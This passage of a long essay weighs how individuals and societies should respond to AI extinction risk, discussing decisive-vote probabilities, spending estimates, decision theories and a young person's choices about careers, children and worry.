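The philosopher Toby Ord found a minimum that needs almost no data. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, considers an election with two candidates and *n* other voters, where *n* is even and the underdog has a probability *p* of winning. He assumes only that the odds have a single peak, so that results become less likely the further they are from the likeliest one. On at least one side of an exact tie there is then no peak, and results become more likely, or at least no less likely, as they approach the tie. The tie must be at least as likely as the average result on that side. There are *n*/2 results there, and their probabilities add up to at least *p*, so

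chance of a tie ≥ *p* ÷ (*n*/2) = 2*p*/*n*

In an election with a million voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance of winning, one vote has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of changing the result.

A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to decide the result, but the result also affects more people, and the two effects roughly cancel out. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett, 2020) concludes that voting is worthwhile for someone who cares about the common good if the chance of casting the deciding vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens, and the better candidate would benefit the average citizen by more than twice the cost of voting. If voting takes an hour that the nurse values at $30, the better candidate has to be worth over $60 per citizen. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth $100,000 to each citizen.

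The philosopher Jason Brennan had calculated a far lower chance of one vote deciding a presidential election, one in a number with 2,660 digits. Ord explains that Brennan's calculation treats every voter as a coin with the same known bias, such as a 50.5% chance of choosing the favourite. Over a hundred million tosses, the result is almost certain to be extremely close to 50.5%, so a tie is practically impossible. But nobody knows the bias that precisely before an election. If it could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance of a tie goes back to roughly 1/*n*. Near-ties also happen in practice, as in 1985, when a single vote decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had almost 2.5 million voters.

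Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, object that the probability distribution of a candidate's vote share may have two peaks. She might be on course for 52% unless a terrorist attack just before the election cuts her share to 48%. A 50% result is unlikely either way. This can happen, but it doesn't always make the chance of a tie small. If the result has a standard deviation of one percentage point around 52% or 48%, a tie still has a chance of about 5/*n*. With a standard deviation of half a point, the chance falls to about 1 in 37*n*, but forecasts are rarely that accurate.

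Letters, protests and donations often have thresholds too. Suppose a committee of Congress holds a hearing on AI for every 10,000 letters it receives. The nurse's letter probably does nothing, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a hearing, so its average effect is a ten-thousandth of a hearing. A threshold can also be blurred, as when a close election may go to a recount and no single vote clearly decides it. Ord points out that many votes then each make a recount, or a win in one, slightly more likely, and the average effect is about the same. The averaging fails only if the nurse knows that the total is nowhere near a threshold, as a voter in Oklahoma does.

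### Is the number invented?

Pollsters can draw on past elections, but there is no record of donations preventing extinction, so the figure of one in a billion for $100 is an assumption. It is a generous one, since it implies that $1 billion would lower the risk by a full percentage point if every gift did as much as the first. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, makes a much more pessimistic assumption. In his main example, spending a year's US output would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Output is about $31 trillion a year, so at that rate $100 lowers the risk by about one in 120 trillion.

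Jones's figure is also a guess, and it applies to spending on a scale that nobody has tried. The first few researchers on a neglected problem may achieve far more per dollar. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. If together they lowered the risk by one percentage point, each lowered it by an average of one in 40,000. That would save 200,000 lives in expectation and be worth $250 to the researcher personally. Someone joining now would probably lower the risk by less than that average, especially if they took a job that another applicant could have done almost as well.

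The nurse doesn't know how much her donation would lower the risk, but she can work out how much it would need to lower it to do more good than giving elsewhere. Suppose a health charity can prevent a death for $5,000, so that $100 prevents a fiftieth of a death. Giving to the AI campaign does more good if it lowers the risk by more than one in 400 billion. At one in a billion it does 400 times as much good as the health charity, and at Jones's rate it does about a 300th as much. The critics are right that a made-up number can't settle the matter. But choosing the health charity because the number is made up still assumes that the campaign's effect is below one in 400 billion. She could improve her guess by finding out what the group has achieved, such as whether a law it drafted has passed.

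Trying to lower the risk could also raise it. A clumsy campaign might discredit the cause, and a safety researcher's discovery might make AI more powerful, much as buying AI shares might speed up its development. If a gift has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected effect is 1.6 lives saved, a fifth of what it would be if the gift were certain to lower the risk. At 51% against 49%, it is 0.16 lives. People can therefore agree on how much a law would change the risk but disagree on whether to support it, because they disagree on whether it would make AI safer.

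Some critics object to tiny probabilities even when the estimate is sound. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that a chance below one in 10,000 was too small for its exact value to matter. In a 2024 post on his blog, *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman replies that one in a million and one in a billion are very different when multiplied by a large benefit. In the nurse's case, a chance of one in a million would mean 8,000 expected lives rather than eight.

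But multiplying tiny chances by huge payoffs can give absurd answers. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save an enormous number of lives by magic. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), a set of course notes, discusses whether expected utility is a good guide when outcomes are this extreme. One remedy is to ignore any chance below a cutoff, such as one in a million.

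A cutoff gives different answers depending on how people divide up an action. If 100,000 donors each lower the risk by one in a billion, their organisation lowers it by one in 10,000. With a cutoff between those two figures, the organisation has a good reason to act, but none of its donors has a reason to fund it. The donation also differs from the mugging because the number of people alive limits its payoff, and large groups can plausibly make a technology safer.

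A person may still care whether they personally make a difference, as well as how many people live. The nurse's $100 almost certainly changes nothing, while $5,000 given to the health charity probably saves someone. If she prefers the surer result, that preference is about her own role, which a calculation of expected lives saved doesn't include.

### What a whole society should spend

A government can prevent free riding by taxing everyone, but it still has to decide how much safety is worth buying. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death, and Jones argues that a similar effort against AI risk would be reasonable. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person.

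In Jones's main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. He calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output a year. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of them it was best to spend nothing, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

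The 15.8% figure looks too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending that share of $85,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000, and in his example it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The likely error is that the formula counts only one year of the spending as a cost. If we count all ten years, the best amount in the main example is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The simulations have the same problem.

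Heavy spending is still worthwhile at the levels of risk many AI researchers report. With the cost corrected, the best amount is about 8% of output a year at a risk of 5%, the researchers' median estimate, and about 16% at a risk of 10%. Jones also leaves out future generations in these calculations. If we add one as large as today's population, using his values, spending about 2.7% of output a year is worthwhile even at a risk of 1%. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of output, "straightforward to justify". That holds at a risk of 5%, where the benefits from the first dollars spent are worth about twice their cost.

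Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk humanity should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. They imagine a planner who acts for everyone and discounts the future by 3% a year. The answer depends almost entirely on how risk-averse the planner is.

| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

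They prefer the middle row. Their figures imply that at a risk aversion of 1.5, people today already have about 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even unlimited wealth isn't worth a small chance of losing everything. At a risk aversion of 1, utility has no upper limit, and the planner accepts a large gamble to become enormously rich. The answer also changes if AI cures diseases. In the slides, Jones estimates that people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates, since they would be trading one danger of dying for another.

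Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even at a risk aversion of 1, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of everyone's consumption every year. They assume that consumption grows by 30% a year, so giving up that much would put people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The figure is the most that removing the whole risk would be worth. To set a budget, a government would still need to estimate how much its spending would reduce the risk.

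### A hundred thousand people who think alike

Now suppose that 100,000 people are deciding whether to give $100, that each gift lowers the risk by one in a billion, and that they all reason the way the nurse does. Together they can lower the risk by one in 10,000, which is worth $1,000 to each of them. The table shows what the nurse gains or loses, counting only her own interests.

| | The other 99,999 give | The others don't give |
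|---|---|---|
| She gives | $900 | −$99.99 |
| She doesn't give | $999.99 | $0 |

Everyone would be $900 better off if they all gave, but the nurse is $99.99 better off keeping her money whatever the others do. Her gift doesn't change how many others give, so under causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects, she should keep the $100.

Other decision theories give a different answer, and a simpler case, a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, shows why. The nurse and an exact copy of her sit in separate rooms, and each can either take $1,000 or have $1 million sent to the other. Sending the million does nothing for the sender, so under causal decision theory the nurse should take the $1,000. Her copy reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000 when each could have had $1 million.

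Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If she sends the million, her copy has almost certainly done the same, so she should send it. She should also send it under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, but for a different reason. This theory treats a decision as the output of a way of reasoning, and the right decision is the output that would have the best results if everyone using that reasoning reached it. The nurse and her copy use the same reasoning, so she can't expect it to produce "send" in one room and "take" in the other.

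Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the nurse can't control the copy's choice, and that she gets $1,000 more by taking the money whatever the copy does. On their view, people who send the million end up richer because their twins are generous, and they would have been even richer if they had also taken the $1,000.

Causal decision theory has more trouble with Death in Damascus, a story Gibbard and Harper introduced into the debate. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or pay to travel to Aleppo, but Death has already chosen a city based on a reliable prediction of where he will be. Whichever city the man settles on, Death is probably there, so he would do better to choose the other. If he follows causal decision theory, he judges each act by its likely effects and keeps changing his mind. Evidential and functional decision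 theory both recommend staying, because he will die either way and staying saves the fare.

Donors can get into a similar loop. Suppose the nurse and her copy can each give $100 to a project that needs only one gift and is worth $1,000 to each of them. If she expects to give, she expects her copy to give too, so her gift is unnecessary. But if she decides not to give, she expects her copy to hold back, so her gift is essential. Under functional decision theory, she compares both giving with neither giving, and she gives because gaining $900 each is better than gaining nothing.

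### Is saving good news?

Evidential decision theory seems to imply that ordinary saving could be good news about AI. Suppose that employees of an AI company have private information about its safety, and that 70% of them save for retirement if the world is going to last, but only 40% if it isn't. An outsider who puts the chance of extinction at 20% should lower it to 12.5% on learning that an employee saves, and raise it to 33% on learning that she doesn't. If the employee values her life at $10 million and treats her own saving as evidence in the same way, the difference of 21 percentage points would make opening an account worth about $2 million to her.

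That would be a mistake, and causal and functional decision theory both avoid it by ignoring the connection. Defenders of evidential decision theory usually reply that she already knows what she has seen inside the company. An outsider can learn something about her private information from her saving, but she learns nothing new about it herself. The nurse also learns nothing new from her own saving, since she has no private information for it to reveal.

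Giving up on prevention matters more if many people decide by the same reasoning, because their combined efforts affect the risk. If the nurse's reasoning leads 100,000 people to stop giving, the risk rises by one in 10,000. Under functional decision theory, that is a reason for her to count their choices along with her own. The increase is still small, so she has no reason to treat her discouragement as a sign that humanity is doomed.

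### How alike are real people?

One commenter on Gelman's blog argues that voting must be rational because the result would be worse if all the rational people stayed at home. Gelman replies that his own case for voting concerns a particular voter who cares about others and is voting in a close, important election. Even if everyone would be better off if they all voted, the commenter's argument works only if other people's choices tend to match the voter's own.

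The connection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each of the other 99,999 people is 10 percentage points more likely to give if the nurse gives. By evidential reasoning, if she gives, she can expect about 10,000 more of them to give too. Those gifts are worth $100 to her, so she breaks even. If the difference is one percentage point, the extra gifts are worth only $10 and she should keep her money.

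Ten percentage points is a large shift to assume for strangers. Many people of the same age, politics and income make similar choices, but the nurse already knows her own age, politics and income, so the shift should reflect only what her decision adds to that knowledge. Suppose she knows that 50 out of 1,000 people like her gave last year. If she treats her own choice as one more observation, it changes her estimate for everyone else by about a tenth of a percentage point, which makes it worth about $1.

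Functional decision theory doesn't rely on such statistics, and it lets the nurse count people who have already decided. But she can count only those who reach their decision by the same reasoning as she does, and she would need about 10,000 of them to justify a $100 gift for her own sake. Most donors give because a friend asked them or a news story upset them, and few have heard of functional decision theory. She also has to subtract opponents who reason the same way. If the argument that persuades 100,000 supporters of a safety law to vote also persuades 80,000 opponents, the supporters' net gain is only 20,000 votes.

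The choice of theory matters much less to someone who cares about others. If 100,000 people each give $100, they spend $10 million and save an expected 800,000 lives, at $12.50 per life. The nurse gets the same figure by considering her gift alone. If that is a good price for saving a life, giving is already the right choice for her under causal decision theory.

Selfish people can also cooperate without resembling each other if they make an agreement. Suppose the nurse promises $100 if all 99,999 others do the same. If the others have signed, signing gets her a $1,000 benefit for $100, so she should sign too under causal decision theory. In practice, one refusal would end the plan, so a pledge would need a lower target, which would let some people free-ride again. AI companies are in a similar position. Jones told Gilson that their race is a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each company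 thinks that slowing down alone would change little. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, and controlling advanced AI through international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

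## The young person's plans and worries: what to study, whether to have children, how much to think about it

Unlike the nurse, a 20-year-old still has to choose a profession, decide whether to have children, and live with frightening news about AI for perhaps the rest of her life. Parv Mahajan's *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (2025), a LessWrong post, describes what this is like. Over one semester, Anthropic's model Claude went from being unable to do his homework to doing it easily. He stopped going to lectures because he could no longer justify the time. He wondered whether his youngest cousin would finish high school, and for months he would look at a leaf or a building and cry because it might all end. He thought his effect on the risk would almost certainly be close to zero, but trying still felt urgent because he might not get another chance.

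Other young readers recognised the feeling. A 15-year-old asked whether to prepare for exams that might be irrelevant in five years, and whether to go to university at all. A 24-year-old software engineer saw no real future in the job and had settled for working on whatever was interesting. Some older readers found the feeling less remarkable. One had grown up expecting nuclear war, and another remembered feeling much the same at 20.

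Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, told Mahajan it was extremely likely that he would live to see his 30s and 40s, and probably even his 100s. Around New Year 2026, Barak then wrote a post titled *You will be OK*. He thinks governments and companies should prepare for unlikely catastrophes, but an individual who faces some probability X of doom, and can't change it, should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X, where their choices matter. They should take sensible precautions, like wearing a seat belt, and then put the danger out of their mind. He points out that a generation of Americans and Russians went about their lives under the threat of total nuclear war.

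### What the critics said

Many commenters objected to the title. One pointed out that "you will be OK" is a factual claim, while most of the post is advice about how to live, and good advice doesn't make the claim true. On 1 January, Barak added a note accepting that a more accurate title would have said that readers will most likely be OK and should spend most of their time acting on that assumption.

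Another commenter replied that an unlikely outcome can still deserve attention. People avoid smoking and dangerous sports even though most of those who take such risks don't die of them, and the commenter would stop thinking about a risk only if it were well under 1%. Barak agreed about dangers a person can do something about. A parody made the same objection more sharply. In it, a ship's captain hears that there is an 80% chance of hitting an iceberg and tells the crew to focus on the other 20%. The captain is wrong to ignore the danger because he can steer. A student has far less influence over AI, but she has some, and the captain's attitude would be disastrous if everybody with a little influence shared it.

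A commenter also objected to Barak's comparison with nuclear war, which Barak had described as something that either happens or doesn't. The commenter replied that simple precautions would have made people much more likely to survive such a war, and thought countries had neglected plans for recovery partly because people assumed they would either escape war or all die. This is the fatalist's mistake about the air-raid shelter, although the commenter thought AI really might leave fewer survivors.

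The most persistent critic, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was worried about more than extinction. The critic argued that someone who comes of age in a bad economy can adjust to it, but nobody can tell today's students whether AI will take over a few per cent of jobs or nearly all of them. The critic also said that experts disagree too widely for trusting them to help, and that only rich people can afford to bet on several outcomes. Barak replied that AI will turn out either well for almost everyone or badly for almost everyone. If so, the choice of a degree matters less than students fear. But the gains from AI could also go mainly to the people who own it, which would make individual fortunes very unequal. Another commenter doubted that long-run benefits would help, because by some accounts wages took up to a century to recover after earlier waves of automation.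 Barak accepted that he had addressed only part of what people fear.

Several readers also mentioned his job. One compared him to a man on a hill telling people in a seaside village not to worry about an approaching tsunami. Barak answered that no hill is high enough to escape extinction, but he conceded that he was comfortable and that students face more uncertainty about work than he does. His stake in OpenAI is a good reason to discount his forecast, but less of a reason to discount his advice about attention, which some of his critics shared. One critic, who thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone, finds that feeling the danger deeply makes it harder to do anything about it.

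### What to study

Barak's rule is sensible advice about what to dwell on, but it can mislead a student who uses it to choose a course. Even in the extinction future, people live through the years before the end, and unpleasant training uses up some of those years. Suppose a 20-year-old is choosing between 12 years of surgical training, which she expects to be gruelling, and a three-year history degree, which she expects to enjoy. The table uses the nurse's probabilities and invented payoffs, measured against taking a job straight away. It assumes that machines replace both surgeons and history graduates in the transformed future, and that extinction comes before either career gets going.

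| Future | Chance | Surgery | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | −3 | +2 |
| Survivable disaster | 10% | +7 | +3 |
| Transformed future | 30% | −3 | +2 |
| Ordinary future | 40% | +12 | +7 |

Surgery has an expected gain of 4.0 points and history 4.1, which is practically a tie. If she followed Barak's rule literally and left out extinction, surgery would win by 5.8 to 4.6. It would also win, by 7 to 5, if she kept extinction and left out the transformed future. With these numbers, surgery stays ahead when only one of the dangers is counted, but the two together eliminate its lead, because each can make a long training worthless.

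How much she would enjoy the training matters more than the exact odds. If she liked learning surgery as much as history, surgery would be worth 2 points in both the extinction and transformed futures, 12 in a survivable disaster and 17 in the ordinary future. It would be at least as good as history in all four and better in two. Her choice of degree doesn't change the odds, so surgery would be the better choice whatever they are. Similarly, after looking for the right response to AI, the 24-year-old engineer kept returning to subjects that would have been appealing anyway.

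The chance that AI will cut her career short also counts against long courses. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AI ends her career, either by killing everyone or by doing the work itself. After 12 years of surgical training, she could expect about 9 years of work before the age of 65, instead of the 33 she would have without AI. After a three-year degree, she could expect about 15 instead of 42. Leaving aside the training itself, for surgery to be the better choice, each year as a surgeon would have to be worth about 1.7 times as much to her as a year in the job she could get with the degree. Without AI, 1.3 times would be enough. People who carry the gene for Huntington's disease make a similar adjustment when they leave education earlier.

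It is hard to know which careers will last. In 2023 Mowshowitz advised readers to learn to code if they were unsure, partly because they would have bigger worries if AI ever wiped out the demand for programmers. Less than three years later, one of Barak's critics was telling students to avoid entry-level software jobs. Mowshowitz had noted that all earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear had been wrong. That record favours courses a student can leave halfway with something useful, and skills that help in several kinds of work. It also favours learning the foundations. People who read advanced material without them often only feel that they understand it, Barak told Mahajan when discussing lectures, and a student with weak foundations will find it harder to change direction later.

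Spending time with friends is worthwhile whatever the forecast, because people enjoy it as they go along. Mahajan was spending hours with his friends. He also reported a lot of loneliness and wasted time, which fits Mowshowitz's warning that living as though the end were near soon stops being enjoyable. Mowshowitz recommends doing the most important things on a wish list early and giving fun a somewhat higher priority, within an otherwise normal life. He argues that someone who gives up normal life loses the ability to relate to other people and finds it harder to admit a mistake, because too much depends on having been right. Even under the shortest forecasts he had seen, a person would live long enough to suffer these effects.

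### Whether to have children

Mowshowitz thinks it still makes sense to have children. He thinks they make the world better even if it then ends, and says he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. Children also give their parents hope and something to protect. He would consider different advice only for the very few people who are unusually well placed to reduce the danger.

A child's risk of dying young from AI depends on the forecast. If the nurse's 20% chance of extinction is spread evenly over the 27 years until she retires, a child born today has about a 14% chance of dying from AI before turning 18. Soares estimates that the child is more likely than not to die before turning ten. Barak observes that people raised families in pre-industrial times, when life was much harder. Close to half the children in many of those societies died before adulthood, so 14% would not have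 seemed high to parents then, though Soares's figure would have.

The philosopher David Benatar makes the best-known case against having children in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Benatar argues that when a person never exists, the absence of their suffering is good even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of their pleasure isn't bad because nobody is deprived of it. He concludes that creating someone always does them some harm, however happy they are. This argument would apply equally in a world without AI, so it can't be a reason for someone who would otherwise want children to change their mind now.

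A narrower objection is that parents shouldn't create a child who is likely to suffer badly or die young. Many people would accept the part about suffering. People disagree more about early death, because eight happy years may be a good life that ends too soon, and the child would otherwise not have lived. On this view, sudden extinction is a weaker reason against having children than a survivable disaster, in which a child might go hungry or lose both parents. One father who replied to Mahajan feared even the futures that others call utopian. He expected humans to become something like pets, and was heartbroken for his children, who were in middle school.

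Parents also give up money and time from the first year, whether or not a catastrophe comes, and a family that loses its income to AI needs larger savings than a single person does. AI makes these ordinary reasons for hesitating somewhat stronger. Someone who wants children and would otherwise have them has to weigh these reasons against years of family life that would begin well before most forecast dates for a disaster.

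A 20-year-old can put off deciding whether to have children for ten years and lose little, and may know much more about AI by then. For a 38-year-old, waiting could mean never having children. It helps to set a date for deciding, as it does for the saver who waits for a signal that the danger has passed.

### When worry is useful

Worrying makes a person's life worse in all four futures, and it can repay them only by changing what they do. Its value is roughly

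(chance that it leads to a useful act) × (gain from that act) − distress

For the nurse, storing water and medicine was worth 0.2 points after subtracting the cost. Suppose a week of worry takes 0.02 points off her payoff and gives her a one in four chance of buying supplies that she would otherwise never buy. That week is worthwhile because its expected benefit is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 points, more than the 0.02 points it takes away. Once she has the supplies, further worry has no benefit, and ten more weeks of it would cancel out the 0.2 points she gained from them.

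People can't simply decide how much to worry. Psychologists define worry as a chain of distressing thoughts and images that is relatively hard to control, according to *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making*, a research review. Worry draws attention to a threat and prompts people to solve the problem or protect themselves, but too much of it can become an anxiety disorder. The nurse can more easily control how many forecasts she reads and whether she reads them late at night.

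Worry seems most useful when it concerns a specific danger with an obvious remedy. *When We Should Worry More* reports an experiment in which people watched a video about melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then received money to spend in a game about lost luggage. Those more worried by the video spent a larger share of the money on sun protection, with a moderate correlation of 0.42. General anxiety was unrelated to this spending, and people who tended to worry about everything had weaker intentions to protect themselves. This doesn't prove that worry caused the spending, since people who already cared about their skin may have been both more worried and more willing to buy sun cream.

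Moderate worry can be more useful than a lot of it. In Live Science's *Don't Worry If You're a Worrier… It Could Be Good for You*, the psychologist Kate Sweeny says that women who worry moderately are more likely to get screened for cancer than those who worry very little or a lot. Sweeny and Dooley's *The surprising upsides of worry* (2017) reviews how worry can motivate people and, in a passage quoted in AB magazine's *When worrying can be positive*, links these benefits to control over the outcome. A person can do a lot about a skin cancer, something about a power cut, and little about a superintelligence. Someone who strongly fears a superintelligence may be too tired or miserable to deal with the smaller dangers.

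Worry can also make bad news easier to take. For *Two definitions of waiting well* (2015), Sweeny and colleagues followed 230 law graduates through the four-month wait for their results in the California bar exam, which they had to pass to practise. The graduates filled in questionnaires before the exam, every two weeks during the wait, and soon after the results. Most of their attempts to feel less anxious failed and some backfired, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find resilience to stress and uncertainty reduces disappointment* (2015). But those who had suffered most during the wait took bad news better and enjoyed good news more. Sweeny explains in ABA Journal's *Worrying has its benefits, study of law grads finds* that the anxious graduates had made backup plans, whereas the calm ones who failed were left "shattered and paralyzed".

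Bracing for the worst could help a student who later loses her career to AI or lives through a disaster, but not one who dies in an extinction, because a backup plan is useful only to someone who survives, as a candidate who fails the bar exam does. Bracing also works less well without a known date for the outcome. In *Bracing Later and Coping Better*, a study of law graduates awaiting bar exam results, those who were naturally more mindful, or who practised mindfulness meditation, managed their expectations better by bracing late in the wait. Nobody can tell a student when the wait for AI is nearly over, and she will get no notice that the danger has passed.

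In Science Friday's *Fear not, worrywarts, there's an upside to those thoughts*, Sweeny advises asking whether anything is left to do and, if not, looking for distraction. Mowshowitz applies much the same test to what he would tell children. He wouldn't hide the danger from his own, but he sees no use in stressing to a child that they may not grow up, since it would only upset them.

Some of Mahajan's readers had learned this through experience. One spent nearly a year burned out and crying at night, but is now much calmer and works on AI safety. Another became depressed at about 20, took up meditation and coaching, and says this gave them more energy and better judgement. People who are still in despair are probably less likely to write comments like these, so the accounts don't show how often people recover.

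### Bad news that nobody can act on

In the standard theory of choice, only outcomes count, so news that a person can't act on does them neither good nor harm. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001), by the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, treats hope and dread as part of a person's present well-being. On this view, a patient who dreads an operation for a month is worse off during that month, even if the operation goes well.

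Suppose the student puts the chance of extinction at 20%. A forecast due tomorrow will move her estimate to either 10% or 30%, and she thinks the two are equally likely. (She can't expect it to lower her estimate on average, or she would have lowered it already.) Whether she should read it depends on how her distress changes with the estimate:

- If her distress is 0.2 points at 10%, 0.5 at 20% and 1.2 at 30%, reading the forecast leaves her with an average of 0.7. She would do better to ignore it and stay at 0.5.
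- If her distress is 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, reading it also leaves her with an average of 0.7, which is better than staying at 0.8.

The first pattern fits someone who can shrug off a small risk but panics as it grows. The second fits someone who is upset by any risk at all, and only slightly more upset by a larger one. If distress rose in proportion to the risk, reading the forecast would make no difference to it on average. Caplin and Leahy's approach therefore gives no general rule against reading bad news, because the effect depends on the reader's temperament.

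Whether she should read the forecast also depends on whether she can act on it. Suppose she hasn't yet chosen between surgery and history. If the forecast is 10%, with the other three futures in their old proportions, surgery is better by about half a point. If it is 30%, history is better by 0.7 points. Knowing which forecast is right would improve her choice by about 0.26 points on average, which is more than the 0.2 points of extra distress in the first pattern, so she should read it. If she has already chosen and can't switch, reading it would only add to her distress on average.

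In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker model people as holding whatever beliefs give them the most well-being overall. The Huntington's researchers used this idea to explain the optimism of people who hadn't taken the test. In the model, a little optimism always leaves a person better off, because it makes her happier at once, while a slight departure from the best plan does almost no harm. Under the retirement formula, a saver with logarithmic utility who believes the chance of extinction is 10% when it is really 20% saves 47 instead of 44, a mistake about as bad as a 0.2% pay cut. Even slightly better sleep from the rosier belief would outweigh that loss.

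This is a plausible account of why people stay cheerful, but it is hard to follow as advice. Someone who knows that her estimate is 20% can't make herself believe 10% just because that would be more pleasant. Self-deception can also harm other people. A voter who halves her estimate of the danger also halves her reason to support a law that would remove it. Her one vote hardly affects whether the law passes, so she loses almost nothing by deceiving herself. But if millions of voters do the same, the law may fail, and everyone faces the greater risk.

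A person can be calm without being optimistic. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky gives his short answer to journalists who ask how he copes with the end of the world, which is that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it isn't about him. A commenter who used to work with hospice patients found that the most peaceful were usually those who had fully accepted that they were dying. Barak thought the comparison far too gloomy, but it shows that acceptance can bring calm too. His own proposal, as he explained in an added note, was a working hypothesis for daily life, so the student can keep her estimate at 20% and spend her afternoon on something else. Mahajan worried, though, that a deep feeling of being okay could slide into an unfounded belief that everything will be okay.

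### Tennis or treaties

The writer C. S. Lewis answered a similar question in 1948, three years after Hiroshima. In *On living in an atomic age*, he advises readers to live as they would have when plague came to London almost every year, or when Vikings might land any night. He argues that everyone was already destined to die, and that scientists had merely added one more way of dying early. If the bomb comes, Lewis wants people to be working, bathing their children or playing darts in the pub, not "huddled together like frightened sheep".

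Lewis knew that readers would reply that the bomb might end civilisation as well as their own lives. He answered that civilisation will end anyway, because the sun and stars will burn out. He compared civilisation to a ship that is certain to sink. Passengers who know this will still care if they hear that the boiler may blow up today, but they will be less frantic than passengers who expected to reach port. Lewis then argued that only a world beyond nature can give human life a lasting meaning, a conclusion that many of his present-day admirers don't share.

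Lewis's comparison with the end of the universe is the weak part of his essay. A reader on LessWrong objected that it matters greatly whether humanity dies out now or lasts thousands or millions of times longer. But Lewis's advice about daily life depends only on the observation that fear does nothing to stop a bomb.

Soares gave his own version of Lewis's scene on the podcast where he discussed his pension. When the bomb comes, he said, "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties" (reported by Gioino). Lewis was writing about how to live with a danger his readers couldn't remove, while Soares was talking about removing it. As with the nurse's donation, the choice depends on whose lives the student counts. Lewis is nearly right if she counts only her own, but lobbying may be worth an evening if she also counts everyone else's.

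She can write to her representative on Tuesday evenings and still play tennis on Wednesdays. Mowshowitz expects people who fight for a safer world to do it better if they also live a normal life, and to be in better shape to do more if they later get the chance. Lewis thought civilisation's best hope lay with people who cared about something else more than civilisation.
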